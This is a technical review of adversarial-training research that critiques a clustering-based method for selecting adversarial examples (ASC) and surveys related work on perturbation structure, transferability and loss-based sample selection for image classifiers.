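Each epoch had one phase on clean images and one on adversarial examples. The perturbation budget was 0.5 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 budget equals 12.75/255, well above the usual 8/255. PGD ran for at most 20 steps. The researchers tried one to ten clusters for k-means and agglomerative clustering. They set λ to 0.5 after searching between 0.1 and 1.0, and gave DBSCAN a radius of 0.5 and a minimum of four points.

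Training used the Adam optimiser, batches of 64, and an initial learning rate of 0.001 that fell by a factor of 10 every 20 epochs. The paper doesn't identify the network or give the total number of epochs. The table shows the highest accuracies obtained, in percent.

| Training | MNIST clean | MNIST FGSM | MNIST PGD | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 FGSM | CIFAR-10 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 98.5 | 17.2 | 13.9 | 83.53 | 10.5 | 1.1 |
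| Ordinary adversarial training | 89.1 | 81.8 | 68.7 | 73.3 | 46.0 | 41.9 |
| K-means | 93.7 | 88.3 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 49.5 | 44.4 |
| K-means with ASC | 94.1 | 88.9 | 83.8 | 75.5 | 49.9 | 44.5 |
| Agglomerative | 92.5 | 87.9 | 82.2 | 73.5 | 46.7 | 42.1 |
| Agglomerative with ASC | 92.7 | 88.2 | 82.7 | 73.7 | 46.9 | 42.4 |
| DBSCAN | 95.4 | 91.7 | 86.6 | 75.1 | 48.5 | 42.9 |
| DBSCAN with ASC | 96.3 | 92.1 | 87.7 | 75.3 | 48.9 | 43.5 |

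The MNIST robust accuracies aren't credible measures of robustness, because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image solid grey, which caps true robust accuracy at 11.35%. Even the undefended network scores above that cap under both attacks. The CIFAR-10 columns are therefore more useful.

The table combines the gain from plain clustering over ordinary adversarial training with whatever ASC adds to plain clustering. Under PGD, the two effects are as follows, in percentage points.

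| Algorithm | Plain clustering, MNIST | Added by ASC, MNIST | Plain clustering, CIFAR-10 | Added by ASC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | +14.4 | +0.7 | +2.5 | +0.1 |
| Agglomerative | +13.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| DBSCAN | +17.9 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +0.6 |

On MNIST, plain clustering accounts for about 95% of the total gain. On CIFAR-10, the choice of algorithm matters more than ASC does. Plain k-means scored 44.4%, while the ASC versions of agglomerative clustering and DBSCAN scored 42.4% and 43.5%. DBSCAN was the best algorithm on MNIST, but k-means was the best on CIFAR-10.

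### The gain from plain clustering

Of these gains, the 2.5 points for k-means on CIFAR-10 are the hardest to dismiss. Every clustering row beats the baseline, which is unsurprising because each clustering figure is the best result from up to ten numbers of clusters, while the baseline has no such setting to vary. One of those settings is a single cluster, which under the random-cluster rule is ordinary adversarial training, so the clustering rows may include a second attempt at the baseline.

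Three runs of PGD training on CIFAR-10 in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* give a rough estimate of this advantage. Their standard deviation was 0.54 points, so the best of ten runs with that spread would exceed the mean by about 0.8 points on average. That could account for the gain from agglomerative clustering and most of the gain from DBSCAN, but not the 2.5-point gain from k-means. The spread comes from a different network and attack, though, and could be larger here.

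Even if the k-means gain is real, the clustering may not have caused it. Selecting only some of the adversarial examples shortens the adversarial phase of each epoch but leaves the clean phase unchanged. The network then trains on a higher proportion of clean images, which could explain why clean accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.6%. A random subset would change the proportion in the same way.

Robust accuracy also rose, although a simple shift towards clean images would normally lower it. This is some evidence that the selection did more than change the mix. But the three researchers collected the maximum clean and robust accuracies, and they don't say whether the numbers in a row come from the same network. The two maximums may come from different settings, in which case no single network need have improved on both.

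### The gain from ASC

ASC itself contributes much less. It adds 0.1 points to k-means on CIFAR-10, or ten of the 10,000 test images. Its largest gain under PGD is 1.1 points, for DBSCAN on MNIST.

The three researchers also repeated the MNIST experiment using PCA or t-SNE to reduce the images to two dimensions before clustering, and the results give an idea of the noise. The reduction shouldn't affect the undefended network, which involves no clustering. (The networks must have trained on the full images, because two numbers per image would hardly be enough to classify handwritten digits with 98% accuracy.) Yet the undefended network's accuracy under FGSM was 17.2% with no reduction, 18.4% with PCA and 20.9% with t-SNE. This 3.7-point range is more than three times ASC's largest gain.

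Ordinary adversarial training, which also involves no clustering, is a fairer basis for estimating run-to-run variation. Its accuracy under FGSM varied much less, at 81.8%, 81.9% and 81.7%. ASC's gains of 0.3 to 0.6 points under FGSM in the main MNIST results would exceed that variation. However, the two rows give very different estimates, and neither was designed to measure this variation.

The same doubt applies to the dimension-reduction results. The three researchers concluded that reduction substantially improved accuracy and that t-SNE consistently beat PCA. But t-SNE's lead under FGSM was at most 0.4 points in the clustering rows, compared with 2.5 points in the row for the undefended network, where t-SNE can't have had any effect.

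The best argument for ASC is that it beat the plain version of the same algorithm in all 12 comparisons of robust accuracy (three algorithms, two attacks and two datasets). If the FGSM and PGD figures come from the same networks, the comparisons cover six pairs of networks, and ASC would win all six by chance one time in 64.

However, tuning could produce the same pattern. ASC has an extra setting, λ, so its best result may be the best of more attempts. If the search over λ turned ten attempts into a hundred, the expected best would rise from 1.54 to 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.54, that adds half a point, about the size of ASC's gains on CIFAR-10. This is an upper estimate, because the researchers say they chose λ on a separate validation set, apparently only once.

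### A DBSCAN radius of 0.5

ASC's DBSCAN results don't fit its reported settings. DBSCAN discards isolated points as noise, so its radius has to suit the distances in the data. *SpaNN* (2025), a method for detecting adversarial patches, uses DBSCAN to group the positions of important neurons in a feature map. ASC seems to have run it on far more dimensions for its main MNIST results. These almost exactly match the results without dimension reduction, so DBSCAN must have used all 784 pixels.

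At that size, a radius of 0.5 is tiny. Two images are within 0.5 of each other only if the squared differences between their pixels add up to no more than 0.25. If a pixel is black in two MNIST images, and FGSM brightens it in one but pushes it darker in the other, where it stays at 0, the values become 0.5 and 0. This pixel alone puts the images 0.5 apart. The difference is at least as large for any other shared starting value. To be neighbours, two attacked images would need nearly identical digits and perturbations with the same sign at almost every pixel.

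The radius is just as restrictive on CIFAR-10. If two copies of the same photograph have each value perturbed by 0.05 up or down, every value perturbed in opposite directions adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared distance, so 25 such values out of 3,072 are enough to reach the radius. Different photographs would be much further apart, and ASC's damage term can't bring them closer because it is never negative.

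With these settings, DBSCAN should label nearly every adversarial example as noise. The network would then train almost entirely on clean images, and its accuracy under FGSM on MNIST should be near the undefended network's 17.2%. If the code treated the noise points as one cluster, the result would be ordinary adversarial training, with an accuracy of about 81.8%. The reported accuracy is 91.7%, higher than either, so the code may differ from the description. For example, the radius may apply to rescaled or reduced data. A radius of 0.5 could be sensible in two dimensions, where the points are much closer together.

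### What the experiments leave out

The most important omission is a control that trains on the same number of adversarial examples, drawn at random instead of by clustering. Clustering changes how many adversarial examples the network trains on, so comparing it with ordinary adversarial training doesn't isolate the effect of clustering, although the researchers chose that baseline because they expected its simplicity to do so. Comparing ASC with plain clustering was the right way to isolate the effect of the new distance.

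They also report no repeated runs. They describe the training as stable and repeatable, and say they used grid search and cross-validation to choose settings that would generalise, but this tuning doesn't show how much the final accuracies vary between runs. Five runs per method with different random seeds would have been enough for a first estimate.

The only attacks tested are FGSM and PGD, and the paper doesn't state PGD's step size. Gaps of a few tenths of a point under PGD could easily disappear or reverse under AutoAttack. In his 2023 thesis, *Повышение устойчивости математических моделей в состязательных сценариях с использованием подходов обобщения*, which has a chapter on ASC, Rasheed acknowledges that his methods don't consider an adversary who adapts to them. This matters less for ASC than for a defence that filters or transforms inputs, because ASC changes only the training and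 leaves an ordinary network that can be attacked directly. A stronger standard attack would be a reasonable test.

The baselines may also be weak. The undefended CIFAR-10 network reached only 83.53% accuracy on clean images, whereas a ResNet-18 normally gets about 95%, so the network was probably small or undertrained. A gain over a weak baseline may not carry over to a strong one, and the paper has no comparison with TRADES or any other established variant of adversarial training.

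Some of the problems with the definitions are easy to fix. Using class probabilities, a symmetric divergence and k-medoids would make the algorithm coherent. The researchers could clear up the rest by releasing their code, but their data statement links only to the datasets. No independent replication of ASC appears to exist.

### Adding examples instead of removing them

The motivation for ASC is the claim that some adversarial examples only add noise to training. The only citation for this claim is to an earlier paper by the same three researchers and two colleagues, *Boosting Adversarial Training Using Robust Selective Data Augmentation* (Rasheed, Khattak and colleagues, 2023). Its method finds the neighbours of each adversarial example in the network's latent features, transforms some of them and adds the results to the training data. This is nearly the opposite of ASC, which clusters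 examples in order to train on fewer of them.

They tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under several attacks and reported significantly better results than adversarial training alone. According to Rasheed's thesis, the average gain was about 3% on adversarial examples and 0.5% on clean ones. Plain k-means on CIFAR-10 had a similar gain on adversarial examples (2.5 to 3.5 points) but a larger one on clean images (2.3 points). The method depends on influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a network's predictions. Rasheed notes that these need to be faster for practical use.

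*Rethinking data augmentation for adversarial robustness* re-evaluated five augmentation methods and found that new methods improved robustness only when combined with classical ones, such as flipping and rotating images, and reduced it when used alone. The probability of applying an augmentation also had a significant effect on robustness. The paper doesn't test Rasheed's method, but its results suggest that a fair comparison would have to use the same classical augmentations, at the same rates, with and without the selected neighbours.

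## Do similar perturbations cause similar errors?

Clustering adversarial examples helps to find redundant ones only if similar examples cause the same misclassification. *Structure Estimation of Adversarial Distributions for Enhancing Model Robustness* relies on this assumption without testing it. For a linear classifier attacked with FGSM, the assumption follows almost directly from the algebra, but only for the perturbations, not for the altered images. In deep networks, perturbations aimed at the same wrong class also seem to share some structure, though an algorithm that compares pixels may not find it.

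### The linear case

A linear classifier gives class k the score z_k = w_k·x + b_k, where w_k holds one weight per pixel and b_k is a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ), and the cross-entropy loss for an image of class y is −ln p_y. Substituting one into the other gives

$$L = -z_y + \ln \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

The gradient with respect to the image is then

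$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_y = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,(w_k - w_y)$$

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to one. Each wrong class k contributes the direction that raises its score relative to the true class's score, weighted by its current probability.

Suppose the classifier gives a handwritten 3 a 90% probability of being a 3, 9% of being an 8, and 1% for the other eight digits together. The gradient is 0.09(w₈ − w₃) plus a remainder from the other eight digits, whose coefficients sum to 0.01. At a given pixel, the remainder can change the gradient's sign only if some other digit's weight differs from w₃ by more than nine times as much as w₈ does. That will happen at a few pixels where w₈ and w₃ are almost equal, but not at most pixels.

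When one wrong class j dominates in this way, FGSM produces the perturbation

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j - w_y)$$

The formula no longer contains the image x, so every image of class y with j as its dominant wrong class gets the same perturbation. This perturbation raises the score of j relative to that of y by the same amount for each image, ε times the sum of |w_j − w_y| over all pixels. If the original gap between the two scores was smaller than this, j overtakes y.

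Even here, the error isn't quite guaranteed to be the same. A third class whose weights differ more from w_y can gain more from the perturbation than j does, and it may end up with the highest score in images where it started close behind j. PGD recomputes its direction at each step, so it would adjust after a step or two, but FGSM computes its direction only once.

The perturbations therefore form clusters, one for each pair of true and wrong class. Ten classes give up to 10 × 9 = 90 pairs. The perturbation that turns a 3 into an 8 is the exact opposite of the one that turns an 8 into a 3, so the 90 patterns come in 45 opposite pairs. (If the code keeps pixels within the valid range, the perturbation that survives depends slightly on the image, because a black pixel can't get darker.)

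The k-means and agglomerative clustering experiments used at most ten clusters, so each cluster would have had to combine several pairs of true and wrong classes. Suppose the weights of different classes at a pixel are independent draws from one distribution. Two perturbations with the same wrong class but different true classes then agree in sign wherever the wrong class has the largest or smallest of the three weights, which happens two-thirds of the time. Two perturbations with the same true class but different wrong classes also agree two-thirds of the time, while perturbations with no classes in common agree half the time. Because the first two rates are equal, the algebra gives no reason to expect ten clusters to group the examples by wrong class rather than by true class or some mixture of both.

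Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) point out in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that with only two classes, a linear classifier's boundary is a flat surface, so the smallest perturbations that cross it all lie along a single line. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples, shows two linear classifiers trained on different subsets of MNIST 3s and 7s. The two learned similar weights, so they have similar adversarial examples.

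### Deep networks

The gradient formula for a deep network is the same, except that the gradient of each score at the image, ∇ₓz_k(x), replaces the fixed weights w_k. This gradient varies from image to image, so two 3s that the network nearly mistakes for 8s get the same FGSM perturbation only if these gradients have the same signs at both images. PGD further weakens the link between similar errors and similar perturbations because it recomputes the gradient at every step, so small early differences between two images' perturbations can grow.

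Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured something close to how much the gradients vary. For each of a large set of ImageNet images, they computed the smallest perturbation that changed the output of CaffeNet, an early image classifier. After scaling these perturbations to equal length, they found that far fewer directions were needed to account for most of them than for random vectors. A random combination of the 100 most important directions, scaled to a length of 2,000 (about 4% of the length of a typical image), changed the label of nearly 38% of new images. An unrestricted random perturbation of the same length changed only 10%.

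This fits the linear picture. In a linear classifier with the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the smallest adversarial perturbation for any image would be a multiple of some difference w_j − w_y, and all such differences fit into 999 of the more than 150,000 dimensions. A nearly linear network would therefore produce a small shared subspace. But such a subspace is also compatible with behaviour that is much less linear, because two perturbations can still differ a lot within 100 shared directions.

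The paper's best-known result is that a single perturbation can fool a network on most images. The algorithm starts with no perturbation and goes through a set of images. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest change that would take the image to the decision boundary, then shrinks the total to fit a size limit. With 10,000 training images and a limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale, the resulting perturbation changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the 50,000 validation images, depending on which of six networks it targeted. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation built from only 500 images worked on more than 30% of unseen images.

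A universal perturbation is a good test of the rationale for clustering because every image receives the same perturbation and only the errors can vary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each ImageNet class to the label that GoogLeNet gave most of its images after the perturbation. The arrows formed separate groups, and within each group most of them pointed to one label. GoogLeNet assigned most of the images to a few "dominant" labels. The researchers hypothesized that these labels occupy large regions of the image space.

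This only partly supports the claim. The same perturbation led to a few different errors out of a thousand possible ones, and which one depended on the true class. The perturbation alone therefore isn't enough to predict the error.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), a later paper with almost the same title, repeated the analysis on VOC2012, a smaller collection of photographs. The links were strongest between labels of the same category, such as cat and dog, and some labels again dominated. This is closer to the linear pattern of class pairs, but the evidence is how layout software arranged a graph, which is hard to quantify. *Label Universal Targeted Attack* (2019) provides the nearest equivalent of ε·sign(w_j − w_y) in a deep network. Its attack searches for one perturbation that takes images of a chosen class to a chosen wrong label.

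All of these perturbations came from searching for a single perturbation that works on many images, so their existence doesn't show that the ordinary perturbations for those images are similar. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also applied an ordinary adversarial perturbation, made for one randomly chosen image, to the other images. It fooled the network far less often than the universal perturbation did at a similar size. However, this might also happen with a linear classifier, because most of the other images belong to different class pairs. A more informative experiment would apply each perturbation only to images with the same true class and dominant wrong class.

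### One error, many perturbations

Even if similar perturbations always caused the same error, very different perturbations could cause it too. A linear classifier mistakes y for j whenever a perturbation raises the score of j enough relative to y. If an image is so close to the boundary that changing half the pixels is enough, an attacker could change only the left half or only the right half. These two perturbations would cause the same error but have no pixels in common, so a clustering algorithm would treat them as unrelated.

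Deep networks allow at least as wide a choice of perturbations. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated that adversarial examples span a continuous region of about 25 dimensions, so about 25 perturbations can be at right angles to one another.

Universal perturbations are just as varied. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues produced five different ones for GoogLeNet by shuffling the order of the images, and the normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1 (identical perturbations would give 1 and perpendicular ones 0). For two patterns whose entries are all +ε or −ε, a value of 0.1 means that they agree on 55% of their entries, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Perturbations with the same general effect can therefore be almost unrelated in pixel space, though these figures don't establish whether all five led to the same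 wrong labels.

The effect on sample selection depends on the attack. FGSM always returns the same perturbation for a given image and network, while PGD may return different ones from different random starting points. If a selection method keeps only one cluster of perturbations for each type of error, the network could remain vulnerable to other clusters that cause the same error.

### Distances between altered images

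ASC and its predecessor compared altered images rather than perturbations. The calculations below show how much this matters, using pixel values from 0 to 1 and Euclidean distance.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and each can change by at most 0.05 in the ASC experiments, so a perturbation has a length of at most 0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.8. The values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of roughly 0.25, so two images picked at random are about √(2 × 0.25² × 3,072) ≈ 19.6 apart.

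When FGSM perturbs both images, they get the same perturbation and stay 19.6 apart if they belong to the same class pair of a linear classifier. If their perturbations have unrelated signs, half of the 3,072 values move 0.1 further apart or closer together. This adds about 15 to the squared distance of 384 and raises the distance to 20.0. The clustering is supposed to detect this difference of about 2% among much larger differences between photographs of different scenes.

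K-means would be unlikely to group the adversarial examples by their perturbations. The algorithm chooses clusters to reduce the total squared distance between points and their cluster centres. Perturbations account for at most 4% of that total here, so grouping them perfectly would reduce it by at most 4%. Grouping the photographs by overall brightness would almost certainly reduce it more.

On MNIST with a budget of 0.5, by contrast, the perturbation can be up to 0.5 × √784 = 14 long, while two random digits are only about 10 apart. As a rough estimate, if every pixel is either black or white, two digits differ at about 105 pixels. If both digits get the same perturbation and the code keeps the pixels in range, each of these differences shrinks by half, and the digits end up about 5 apart. If the signs of their perturbations are unrelated, they end up about 11 apart, mostly because of pixels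 where the originals were identical.

| | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.05 | MNIST, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum length of a perturbation | 2.8 | 14 |
| Distance between two original images | 19.6 | about 10 |
| After identical perturbations | 19.6 | about 5 |
| After perturbations with unrelated signs | 20.0 | about 11 |

Clusters of altered MNIST images could therefore reflect the perturbations, at least for a nearly linear network. At the more common MNIST budget of 0.3, the last two distances would be about 7 and 9, still visibly different. On CIFAR-10, the clusters should mostly contain pictures that looked alike before the attack. This might help explain why clustering appeared to help much more on MNIST in the ASC experiments, but the larger gain could just as well come from the impossible robust accuracies at the budget used in those experiments.

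Zheng and Li (2025) give theoretical support for this in *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study*, which works out when a small change to the data leaves a clustering unchanged. They studied convex clustering, which gives every point its own centre and penalises differences between centres, so that the centres of similar points merge. The strength of the penalty has to lie between a lower limit that grows with the distances inside the clusters and an upper limit that grows with the distances between them. If the strength still lies between the limits after the perturbation, the clusters stay the same. In their experiments, moderate perturbations had no effect, and larger ones changed the clusters in steps.

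CIFAR-10 photographs don't form the well-separated groups that the theorem requires, and k-means is not the algorithm it covers. An attack will move some images near the edge of a cluster into another cluster. But if the perturbations are small compared with the distances between clusters, the altered images will form nearly the same clusters as the originals, so the method could have clustered the clean images instead.

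### What to group if errors are the target

Clustering the perturbations is better than clustering the altered images, but neither is necessary. After the attack, one forward pass gives the network's wrong label, and the dataset already contains the correct one. Sorting the examples by these two labels produces the 90 groups directly, without a distance measure or a preset number of clusters.

Clustering could still be useful within a group, for example to separate several kinds of perturbation that all make the model classify cats as dogs. Clustering the perturbations alone would then make sense.

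An adversarially trained network may classify half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so these images can't be sorted by the network's wrong answer. The wrong class with the highest probability would be a reasonable substitute, since it dominates the gradient in the linear case.

Selecting samples from these groups in proportion to their size would give almost the same mix as selecting at random. If 500 of the 50,000 training images belong to one class pair, a random 30% of the data will contain about 150 of them, with a standard deviation of about 10. To beat random selection, a method based on class pairs would have to train more on some errors than on others, and its designers would need a reason to expect that to help.

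### Perturbations as features of a class

So far, the comparison has relied on pixels, but perturbations can have something in common that pixel distances miss. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial perturbations contain real information about the wrong class. They called this information "non-robust features". With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature f is a number computed from the image that tends to match the label. It is useful but non-robust if an attacker can reverse the match within the budget:

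$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over images x and their labels y. Ordinary training does not penalize a classifier for using such features, because they improve its accuracy on unaltered images.

To test the idea, they perturbed each training image so that an ordinary network would assign it to a chosen target class, then relabelled the image as that class. The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, since a picture of a dog might be labelled as a cat. They trained new networks from scratch on these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled images. The table gives test accuracy in percent. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

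| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed towards a class fixed by the true class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing because the images' visible content is misleading. If all training images labelled "cat" show dogs, a network that learns from the visible animal will call real dogs cats. A network can reach 43.7% only by learning from the perturbations. In the random version, Gabriel Goh found that a small amount of the accuracy can come from visible content.

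For this to work, the perturbations towards "cat" must share something that also occurs in real photographs of cats. This is good evidence that perturbations aimed at the same error resemble one another in some sense. However, a deep network had to train on tens of thousands of examples to extract the resemblance, so k-means might not find it from pixel distances. The near-perpendicular universal perturbations also suggest that pixel distances can be a poor guide.

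Some perturbations don't contain any such features. Preetum Nakkiran, whose work Ilyas and colleagues cite, constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and found that a new network couldn't learn a good classifier from them. So the shared structure is common in standard attacks, but adversarial examples can exist without it.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that non-robust features were useful to networks trained in the same general way, but not across different approaches. The approaches included supervised learning with labels and contrastive learning, which learns to recognise different views of the same image. Adversarial examples made for one approach also transferred poorly to the others. These results weaken the claim that the features belong to the data itself. They matter less for adversarial training, where the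 network that generates the examples is normally the one that trains on them.

### The same example on a second network

If the error depended only on the adversarial example, a second network should make the same mistake as the first. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, using three ten-class datasets (CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and STL-10). They took images that both networks classified correctly, attacked them using one network (the source), and kept those that fooled it. The other network (the target) could then give the correct answer, make the same mistake, or make a different one.

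When an image fooled both the source and the target model, both usually made the same mistake. For instance, 5,000 CIFAR-10 images were perturbed to make a ResNet-18, the source, predict a randomly chosen wrong class. Of the images that fooled the ResNet-18, 676 also fooled the target, a VGG-16, and 426 of those (63%) caused the same mistake in both models. If the VGG-16's errors had been spread at random over the nine wrong classes, about 11% would have matched.

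The more similar two networks were, the more often they made the same mistake, but some mistakes always differed. On STL-10, different mistakes made up about 20% of outcomes for targeted one-step attacks even when the two networks had the same architecture and starting weights. Larger perturbations produced more identical mistakes without reducing the number of different ones.

Waseda and colleagues' explanation is that one adversarial example can contain features of two wrong classes, and that different networks rely on different ones. To test this, they designed an attack that uses a single perturbation to push two networks towards different classes. It succeeded on more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images. They then trained new networks on these images, labelled either with the first network's wrong class or with the second's. In seven of the eight CIFAR-10 runs, accuracy on ordinary test images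 was between 50.1% and 71.0%, so the images contained usable features of both classes. The eighth run reached only 10.2%. The researchers counted this as above the 10% expected from guessing, but the difference is too small to count as evidence.

An example's error therefore depends on the network as well as on the perturbation. Waseda and colleagues also compared source networks with earlier versions of themselves. Even these pairs made different mistakes, but they shared more mistakes than most pairs did, so a grouping by error should become outdated only gradually as a network trains.

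They also found that attacking the ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 together made errors more consistent. Identical mistakes on the VGG-16 nearly doubled, from 426 to 842, while different ones fell slightly, from 250 to 216. However, the attack was weaker against the ResNet-18 itself, failing on 1,988 of the 5,000 images instead of 414. Examples like these might form cleaner clusters, but they would be less useful for training the ResNet-18 because they are no longer close to its worst case.

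### Clusters in the network's own features

Adversarial examples group by error most clearly in a network's representation of them. In *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020) trained a network on MNIST to map each image near the centre assigned to its digit. The network classified each image by its nearest centre. For one target digit at a time, they attacked images of all the other digits using PGD with a budget of 0.3, then plotted the results in two dimensions with t-SNE. The attacked images clustered by target digit, regardless of which digit they really showed. Similar plots for an ordinary classifier and several existing detectors also showed adversarial examples overlapping with genuine ones.

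Joe and colleagues considered the clusters surprising because a 3 and a 7 that have been perturbed so the network classifies them as an 8 still look nothing like an 8. But the attack in the main experiment minimised the distance to the target's centre. Its successful results had to end up near that centre, whatever the original digit, so they cluster partly because of the set-up. The set-up less obviously explains why they formed their own groups beside the genuine digits, although t-SNE plots are a weak basis for judging the size of the gap.

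An untargeted attack would also produce some grouping in the latent features of an ordinary classifier. The classifier's last step is linear, so all inputs that receive the same label lie in one region of the latent space, bounded by flat surfaces. Clustering the latent features therefore recovers much of the information in the predicted label, which is available without clustering.

The overlap creates another problem for sample selection. If a 3 and a 5 are both misread as 8s and lie among the real 8s, their features mostly reflect the predicted class rather than the true one. Adversarial training has to teach the network to separate the 3 from the 5, so treating them as interchangeable would be a mistake. Adding the true labels would fix this, but the method would then again be close to sorting examples by their true and predicted classes.

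### Traces of the attack

Perturbations also differ for reasons unrelated to the error. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (Nicholson and Emanuele, 2023) aimed to identify the attack that produced an adversarial example. Nicholson and Emanuele attacked images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with five methods, including FGSM and PGD. They used four budgets for each of four methods and one setting for the fifth, which gave 17 combinations. A ResNet-50 trained on the perturbations alone identified the right combination 99.4% of the time, averaged over four runs with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, compared with about 6% for guessing.

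A defender normally sees only the altered image, so Nicholson and Emanuele also estimated the perturbation by compressing the image as a JPEG and subtracting the result from the uncompressed version. Accuracy was still about 85%.

Attacks also leave traces inside the network. *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors* (Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues, 2021) reduced the values in a hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network to 176 statistics per image and used them to distinguish 11 attacks. It reached 93.5%, but only after merging the attacks that were hardest to tell apart. *Perturbation Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in the Spatial Domain* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve) likewise found that each of the four attacks it compared left its own pattern.

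These results are compatible with the idea that perturbations contain information about the error, since a perturbation can contain information about both the attack and the error. But any method that clusters a mixture of attacks risks grouping examples by attack instead of by error. K-means can detect some of the differences between attacks without a trained network. An FGSM perturbation at 8/255 is eight times as long as one at 1/255, so clustering by distance would separate the budgets before the errors. *Structure Estimation of Adversarial Distributions for Enhancing Model Robustness* describes generating examples with both FGSM and PGD. If the researchers pooled them before clustering, some of the clusters may have separated the attacks. Using one attack with one budget avoids this problem.

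### Training on a few representative perturbations

If the perturbations did fall into neat clusters, would training on a few representatives protect a network against the rest? Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested something close to this. They computed ten different universal perturbations for VGG-F, a network that a universal perturbation fooled on 93.7% of validation images. They then trained the network for five more epochs, adding one of the ten to each training image with a probability of one half and adjusting its strength to the image.

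A new universal perturbation computed for the retrained network still fooled it on 76.2% of images. The researchers then computed ten more perturbations for the retrained network and trained for another five epochs, after which the rate was 80.0%. Further rounds did not bring the rate below 76.2%.

The experiment is a limited test of clustering, because universal perturbations aren't cluster centres and five epochs is a short time. But the failure is what we would expect if many different perturbations cause the same errors. The network became somewhat resistant to the ten perturbations used in training, and the attack then found another direction. A method that trains on representatives would therefore have to keep finding new ones.

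## Selecting by loss or by closeness to the decision boundary

Several methods score each example separately instead of comparing examples with one another, as clustering does. They use either the example's loss or its closeness to the decision boundary, the surface where the network's prediction changes. This is much simpler than clustering because it needs one number per image and no distance matrix. The best-known of these methods raised accuracy under PGD by almost six points, but under AutoAttack its accuracy was far lower than that of ordinary adversarial training.

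Selecting by loss and selecting by closeness to the boundary can pick different samples. If a network gives a photograph of a cat a 45% probability of being a cat and 40% of being a dog, the photograph is near the boundary and its loss is −ln 0.45 ≈ 0.8. If the network instead gives it 1% for cat and 98% for dog, the loss is 4.6, but the photograph is far from the boundary, on the wrong side. Selecting by loss favours the second case, in which the photograph might also be mislabelled.

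### Keeping the highest losses in each batch

The most direct approach ranks the examples in each mini-batch, the small group of images behind a single training update. Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training with informed data selection*, do this in four steps:

1. Draw a batch of clean images.
2. Attack each image with PGD and add the attacked versions to the batch, which doubles its size.
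3. Run the whole batch through the network and compute every example's loss.
4. Update the network using only the examples with the highest losses, normally the top half.

The paper reports results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Keeping half the examples gave slightly higher clean accuracy than keeping all of them, and about the same robust accuracy. Keeping fewer than half brought no further gain. The paper shows these accuracies only as graphs.

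Training for 200 epochs took 19,771 seconds instead of 20,200, a saving of 2.1%. The saving is small because the selection comes after the attack.

Unlike the clustering experiments, this one had a control that trained on clean and adversarial examples picked at random. Selecting by loss did better, especially in clean accuracy. However, the researchers tested only with PGD, which they preferred to AutoAttack because it takes less computation. The mix of examples also differed from the control's. The loss-based selection started with mostly adversarial examples and took more clean ones after a few epochs, which could account for the higher clean accuracy. A stricter control would have matched the proportion of clean examples in each epoch and picked the examples at random.

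The shift towards clean examples is odd in itself. Since the purpose of an attack is to raise the loss, an attacked image should nearly always rank above its clean version, and clean images should never outnumber attacked ones in the top half. The paper's formula for the loss may be relevant here. For ten classes with scores z_k, it works out to

$$E = 10\,\ln\sum_{k} e^{z_k} - 1$$

This formula measures how large the scores are, regardless of whether the highest one belongs to the correct class. It would favour images the network is confident about, which are more often clean. The formula may be a misprint for the ordinary cross-entropy loss, but if the code used it, the method wasn't selecting by loss.

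Mendonça and colleagues also tried an automatic rule that, after each epoch, multiplies the selected portion of the batch by one minus the accuracy. At a constant accuracy of 50%, this would leave less than 1% of the batch after seven epochs. Yet this version took 20,161 seconds, longer than selecting a fixed half of the batch, so the code probably didn't follow the rule as described.

### Choosing images by their previous attack

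Choosing images before the attack saves more time, but it requires estimating how damaging their adversarial examples will be. In *Case-Aware Adversarial Training*, Fan, Liu and Chen (2022) estimate this from the previous attack on the same image. They found that the network's predictions for an image's adversarial examples were similar from one training iteration (one batch) to the next.

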